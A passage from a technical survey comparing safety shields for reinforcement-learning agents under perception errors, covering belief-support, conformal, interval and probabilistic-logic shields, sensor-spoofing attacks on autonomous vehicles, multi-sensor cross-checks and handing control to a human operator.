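where $\rho(s)$ is the probability of reaching the state and $Q$ is the value of each action. Suppose moving right is worth 6 more than the next best action when the car is about to pass its exit. If a false block prevents the move on one trip in 50, the average loss is 0.12 per trip. The same block on an empty stretch of road costs almost nothing. (An agent that can predict the block may lose less, for instance by changing lane earlier.)

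In a chase on a small grid, always removing the action "up" did no harm because the agent found another route. Its average reward was 0.71, compared with 0.70 when it had all its actions. When an adversary chose which action to remove in each position, the reward fell to -0.58.

More training under the hostile mask did not help the poker players recover. In Leduc, a player that faced the mask only after training scored -0.58, while one that continued training under it scored -2.65. A likely reason is that the opponent was also learning and could exploit the forced moves.

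These are small games with at most five actions. Choosing which actions to remove did not always do more damage than removing them at random. In the simplest game, with four of its six states affected, random removal did more damage (-0.41 compared with -0.28). An attacker who can only falsify a car's sensor readings would have less control than Kujur's adversary, because the false readings would have to produce the intended mask. The study therefore shows how harmful well-placed false blocks can be, but not how easily someone could cause them through the sensors.

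Work on defences has focused on safety filters for systems with known dynamics. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) covers flight control under sensor spoofing. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) use a filter that accounts for every state the system could be in, given the readings, in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*.

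## Masks that allow for errors of perception

A masking program can keep track of several states the agent might be in, rather than treating the perceived state as the true one, and permit only actions that are safe enough across all of them. Four designs work this way, and they differ in what the designers have to know about perception. The least demanding needs only a list of the readings each state can produce, and the most demanding needs a perception network whose probabilities are correct.

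### Belief-support shields

The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* uses a list of all the states the agent could be in, called the belief support. The program updates the list after every step:

1. For each state on the list, it finds every state the action could have led to.
2. It removes the states that could not have produced the new reading.

The shield permits an action only if, whatever the next reading is, the agent will still have a strategy that is certain to avoid the forbidden states and eventually reach its goal. The same strategy has to work for every state the agent might be in. Suppose a car must leave its lane and only one of the two neighbouring lanes is free, but the car can't tell which. Each of the two possible states has a safe move, but no move is safe in both, so the shield has to keep the car from getting into this position.

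An agent that starts with such a strategy and obeys the shield never reaches a forbidden state. The proof uses no probabilities, but the designers must know which transitions and readings are possible. If the only aim is to avoid forbidden states, the model can safely contain transitions that never happen. (One sentence in the paper states this condition backwards.) Omitting a possibility is dangerous, because if the model doesn't allow for a camera failing to detect a stopped lorry, one such error removes the true state from the list.

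The shield prevented every violation in the six grid worlds and also made learning faster. In Obstacle, the agent crosses a grid with hidden traps and is unsure of its own position. An untrained agent choosing actions at random hit a trap after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it could not hit a trap and it reached the goal after about 47 steps, so it found the reward before it had learned anything.

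Some agents received the list of possible states and the shield's recommended actions as inputs but were free to ignore them. They did far worse than shielded agents that received only the raw readings, so the information alone did not have the same effect as the shield.

The shield made little difference in Evade, where the agent must reach an exit before a faster robot catches it. It seldom removed an action, and when it did, the agent usually had an equally good alternative, such as scanning the grid for the robot. The collisions the shield prevented were also unlikely to happen without it. In Refuel, where a rover must not run out of energy, the shield lowered the reward when episodes were very short. Unshielded agents often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while shielded agents turned back to recharge.

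The main weakness of this design is that a state with a probability of 0.0001 restricts the agent as much as one with a probability of 0.5.

### Conformal shields

Scarbro and colleagues leave unlikely states off the list. They use conformal prediction, which turns a network's single answer into a set of answers:

1. The designers collect calibration images for which they know the true state.
2. For each image, the program computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true state.
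3. The program sets a threshold that a chosen share of the scores, such as 95%, do not exceed. With 825 images, this is the 785th smallest score.
4. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the set contains the true state with a probability of at least 95%, which is called the coverage. The shield then permits an action only if it is permitted in every state in the set $C$:

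$$\hat m(C,a) = \min_{s \in C} m(s,a)$$

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.6 to a vehicle on the right, 0.3 to a vehicle on the left and 0.1 to no vehicle, and the threshold is 0.8. The scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so the set contains the first two states and the mask excludes both lane changes.

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated taxiing task, with a small wheeled robot in place of an aircraft. They collected 5,500 camera images and used 15% of them for calibration. They divided distance from the centre line into five ranges and heading into three, which gave 15 states. The agent could go left, right or straight. The shield limited the risk of failure over the next five steps to 10%, 20% or 30%, and the coverage was 95%, 99% or 99.5%.

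Higher coverage reduced failures but also produced larger sets, so the agent more often had no permitted action. At 95% coverage the agent rarely got stuck, and in some settings it completed more runs than an agent whose shield relied on the network's single prediction, but at higher coverage it completed fewer.

Scarbro and Mangal later measured this trade-off over runs of 20 steps. With 99.5% coverage, 12.5% of runs failed, 85.5% got stuck and 2% finished safely. With 95% coverage, none got stuck but 75% failed. One reason for the failures is that the coverage applies to a single image, not a whole run. If errors were independent, the chance that all 20 sets in a run contain the true state would be only 36% at 95% coverage, compared with 90% at 99.5%.

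Scarbro and colleagues wanted to prove that, with the chosen probability, a permitted action's true risk is within the limit. They did not prove this, because the calibration images come from a different distribution than those seen in operation. They collected the calibration images by placing the robot at random on the taxiway, but in operation the agent's actions determine where it goes.

For example, suppose coverage is 98% near the centre line and 68% near the edge, and nine out of ten calibration images come from near the centre. Average coverage is 95%, but it falls to 68% when the agent drifts to the edge. Conformal prediction can't easily fix this, since *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) notes that coverage for each particular input is impossible without strong assumptions. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration images with the shielded agent,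 rebuilding the shield and repeating, but they have not tried it.

### Interval shields

Scarbro and Mangal estimate perception errors separately for each true state, so it no longer matters how often the agent visits each one. From labelled data, their program counts how often each state produces each reading and computes a confidence interval for that rate. It then tracks the agent's belief, meaning the probability of each state given all readings and actions so far. Because the error rates are intervals, many beliefs are consistent with the same history. The shield permits an action if

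$$\min_{b} \sum_s b(s)\,m(s,a) \ge \beta$$

where the minimum is over all consistent beliefs $b$. In other words, the action must be safe with a probability of at least $\beta$ even under the least favourable belief.

Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the calculation with two abstract states, which could stand for a left-hand lane that is free or occupied. Before the next reading, the probability that the lane is free lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector reports "free" 70% to 90% of the time when the lane is free, and 20% to 40% of the time when it is occupied. If it now reports "free", the lowest probability consistent with these figures is

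$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.54$$

and the highest is 0.87. With $\beta = 0.6$, the shield blocks moving left. A shield that used the middle of each interval would calculate 0.73 and permit it. If the lane stays as it is and the detector reports "free" again, the lowest probability rises to 0.67 and the interval shield permits the move too.

The second reading helps only if its errors are independent of those in the first. If sun glare caused an error in the first reading, it will probably cause the same error in the second, and the shield will wrongly treat the two readings as independent evidence.

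Scarbro and Mangal prove that, with high probability over the labelled data, an agent stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$, where $\gamma$ is the chance that an action permitted in the true state keeps the agent in the safe set. Like the multi-step bound for risk limits, this guarantee weakens quickly as $H$ grows. With $\beta = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$, the bound is 36% over 20 steps, while 66% of the runs in the taxiing test avoided failure.

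The next table adds more shields and tests to the earlier comparison. Each entry gives the share of runs that failed, then the share that got stuck. The single-estimate shield is the earlier version that used current and past readings, without intervals. The sampled version of the interval shield checks 500 beliefs instead of bounding all of them, so the proof does not apply to it.

| Test | States | Readings | Belief support | Single estimate | Interval | Sampled interval |
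|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | 16 | 16 | 9% / 91% | 35.5% / 15.5% | 25.5% / 21.5% | 26.5% / 26.5% |
| Obstacle | 50 | 3 | 1% / 99% | 16% / 52.5% | 5.5% / 80.5% | 8.5% / 86% |
| Pole balancing | 82 | 82 | 1.5% / 0% | 1.5% / 0% | Not feasible | 0.5% / 0% |
| Refuel | 344 | 29 | Not feasible | 0% / 84% | Not feasible | 0% / 100% |

The interval shield had fewer failures than the single-estimate shield in both tests where it could run. The gain is clear in Obstacle but less certain in taxiing, because Scarbro and Mangal chose each shield's best setting from the same runs they report.

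Greater safety also meant fewer completed runs. At the settings with the most safe completions, the single-estimate shield finished 63% of taxiing runs and the interval shield finished 53%. In Refuel, a shield that used only the current reading completed 97% of runs, and the other 3% failed.

The belief-support shield did badly in taxiing because almost every reading there could come from several positions, and no list of states had a safe strategy, so the shield's guarantee never applied. Its few failures in the other tests probably came from readings that never occurred in the data. Scarbro and Mangal built the shield from estimated rates, which are zero for such readings, but the tests could still produce them.

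The interval shield does not scale well. After every reading, the program solves optimisation problems to find the highest and lowest probability of each state, and each problem grows with the number of states. A decision in the taxiing test took 83 milliseconds, compared with 0.009 milliseconds for the single-estimate shield. A car at 20 m/s travels 1.7 m in 83 milliseconds, and a model of real traffic would have far more than 16 states.

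### Probabilistic logic shields

Yang and colleagues don't sort actions into permitted and excluded ones. Their shield multiplies each action's probability by the probability that the action is safe, then renormalises:

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b P(\text{safe} \mid s,b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}$$

Neural networks estimate the probabilities of facts such as "there is a vehicle on the right", and a logic program combines these estimates with rules that the designers write. Suppose the networks estimate an 80% probability that there is a vehicle to the right of the car near its exit and, under one rule, moving into an occupied lane causes a crash 90% of the time. Moving right is then safe with a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

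| Action | Original policy | Probability of being safe | Logic shield | Mask with a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 0.20 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Move left | 0.07 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Move right | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Brake | 0.20 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The logic shield cuts the probability of a crash from 38% to 18%, but the mask cuts it to zero. If the detector's estimate were 40%, the mask would permit the move, and the probability of a crash would be 19% with the mask and 15% with the shield.

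This is a soft constraint. Multiplying by 0.28 is equivalent to subtracting 1.27 from the action's logit, and a large enough logit outweighs that. If the logit for moving right rose from 2 to 10, the car would move right 99.9% of the time despite a 72% risk of crashing. The shield rules out an action completely only when the action's probability of being safe is exactly zero, and a network's estimates rarely lead to that.

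In return, the agent can learn about dangerous actions without trying them. Yang and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective, the negative logarithm of the shielded policy's probability of being safe. In the example, whichever action the car took, the gradient of this penalty lowers the logit for moving right by 0.16 and raises the others slightly (before multiplying by the learning rate and the penalty's weight). An ordinary mask gives an excluded action's logit no gradient. The penalty also gives it none if the action is certainly unsafe, because the action's shielded probability is then zero whatever its logit.

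Yang and colleagues tested the shield on three games, with two versions of each. In Stars the agent must avoid fires, in Pacman it must avoid moving ghosts, and in Car Racing it must stay off the grass. They compared agents using this shield with agents that had no shield and agents whose shield rounds each sensor reading to yes or no and rejects unsafe actions. The table shows violations during training with noisy sensors. Each task has its own scale, on which 0 means no violations.

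| Task | No shield | Rejection shield | Logic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars 2 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The logic shield did better than the rejection shield in five of the six tasks, but probably not because it handles uncertain readings better. Its average advantage was 0.23 with noisy sensors and 0.24 with perfect ones, and the rejection shield did no worse with noise than without it. The noisy sensors were more than 99% accurate, so the tests involved little uncertainty. The penalty seems to matter more, since removing it raised the logic shield's average with noisy sensors from 0.33 to 0.49.

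Many of the remaining violations came from limits of the safety model. For instance, the sensors in Car Racing do not measure the car's momentum. Looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations in Pacman from 0.82 to 0.57, but evaluating the safety program with a four-step lookahead took 27 seconds.

### What a deliberate attacker can do

Statistical guarantees assume that future errors will resemble those in the data. An attacker deliberately causes errors for their effect, so a false reading that occurred once in a thousand test images may occur whenever it would cause harm.

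An interval shield combines readings over time, which protects against random errors but strengthens the effect of a sustained attack. Suppose the left-hand lane is occupied and an attacker makes the detector report "free" at every step. The shield's model puts the rate of this error at no more than 40%, so each new report counts as further evidence that the lane is free. After six reports, which take three seconds at two readings per second, the shield's lowest estimate of the probability that the lane is free has risen from 0.40 to 0.95.

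A belief-support shield doesn't assume any error rates, but it removes the true state from its list of possible states if the agent receives a reading that is impossible in that state according to the model. The designers could allow for any reading in any state, but then the readings would carry no information and the agent would often be stuck. A logic shield relies directly on the network's probabilities. If an attacker causes the network to assign a 99% probability to the right-hand lane being free, the shield calculates a 0.99 probability that moving right is safe and has almost no effect.

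*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) restores conformal prediction's coverage guarantee under attacks that change the input by no more than a fixed amount. For each possible answer, the method computes a lower bound on the score over all inputs within that distance of the altered one, and it includes the answer if the bound is below the threshold. The original input is within that distance, so the true answer stays in the set at least as often as it would without an attack. The guarantee covers slight changes to an image's pixels, but projecting a picture of a vehicle onto the road could easily exceed the limit.

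Designers can also calibrate on images they have attacked themselves. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) shows that coverage can then stay within a band, such as 87% to 93% for a target of 90%, over a range of attack strengths. Calibrating with a stronger attack shifts this range towards stronger attacks without widening it, so designers still have to guess how strong the real attack will be.

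Even when prediction sets keep their coverage under attack, they may be too large to be useful to a shield. In experiments with image classifiers, *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that three conformal methods kept good coverage under strong attack, but their sets contained nearly every class. A shield with such sets would permit only actions that are safe in almost every state, and often no such action exists. An attacker may want to enlarge the sets, since that can be enough to stop a shielded car. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* provides guarantees against attackers who try to push the true answer out of the set, but not against those who try to enlarge the set.

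### Independent sensors

If an attacker controls only some of the sensors, the program can compare readings across sensors. *Resilient Distributed Estimation* (2017) states that a program that receives all the readings can recover the true value if and only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. *Robust State Estimation against Sparse Integrity Attacks* (2016) proves that an estimator is not robust once more than half are compromised.

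*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes a simple cross-check for when up to $q$ of $N$ sensors may be under attack. The program forms every group of $N-q$ sensors, measures how far each group's members are from the group's average, and uses the average of the group with the smallest spread. If $N$ is more than $2q$, every group contains at least one sensor that is not under attack, which limits how far the average can be from the true value.

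Suppose the true gap to an obstacle is 34 m and the mask permits keeping speed only at gaps of 35 m or more. Two intact sensors read 34.2 m and 33.9 m, and an attacked one reads 40 m. The program averages the two closest readings to get 34.05 m, so the mask correctly blocks the action. But a subtler attack could succeed. If the intact sensors read 34.6 m and 33.4 m, a false reading of 35.7 m is closer to 34.6 m than 33.4 m is. The average is then 35.15 m, and the mask permits the action. The designers therefore need a safety margin that allows for ordinary sensor noise.

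*Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018) extends the idea to systems whose state changes over time and to attackers who can switch between sensors. Testing every group quickly becomes a lot of work, since there are 210 groups for ten sensors with up to four under attack.

The rule for combining sensors determines which errors remain. The next table uses the earlier illustrative detector, which misses 2% of obstacles and gives a false alarm in 1% of clear steps, and assumes that detectors err independently. In the last two columns, an attacker controls one detector and tries to cause the error shown in that column.

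| Detectors | Missed obstacles | False alarms | Missed obstacles under attack | False alarms under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Two, either can block | 0.04% | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| Three, majority decides | 0.12% | 0.03% | 4% | 2% |

With two detectors, the attacker can stop the car at will but can seldom hide an obstacle, and with three, neither attack is reliable. These figures depend on the detectors failing independently. Three identical cameras may all mistake the same projected image for a vehicle, which effectively gives the attacker control of all three. Sensors that work on different physical principles, such as a camera and lidar, are less likely to fail together.

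### Handing control to a person

A stuck state can also be a warning that perception has become too uncertain for automatic control. Scarbro and colleagues suggested stopping or handing over control at that point, but they did not test this. Scarbro and Mangal ended a run when the agent got stuck.

In the tests, the interval shield got stuck in about one taxiing run in five, and the conformal shield with 99.5% coverage in more than four out of five, although each run lasted only 20 steps. At these rates, a human operator would probably have to take over often. The operator would also have to do so when the shield can't find any action it considers safe, possibly with little time to react.
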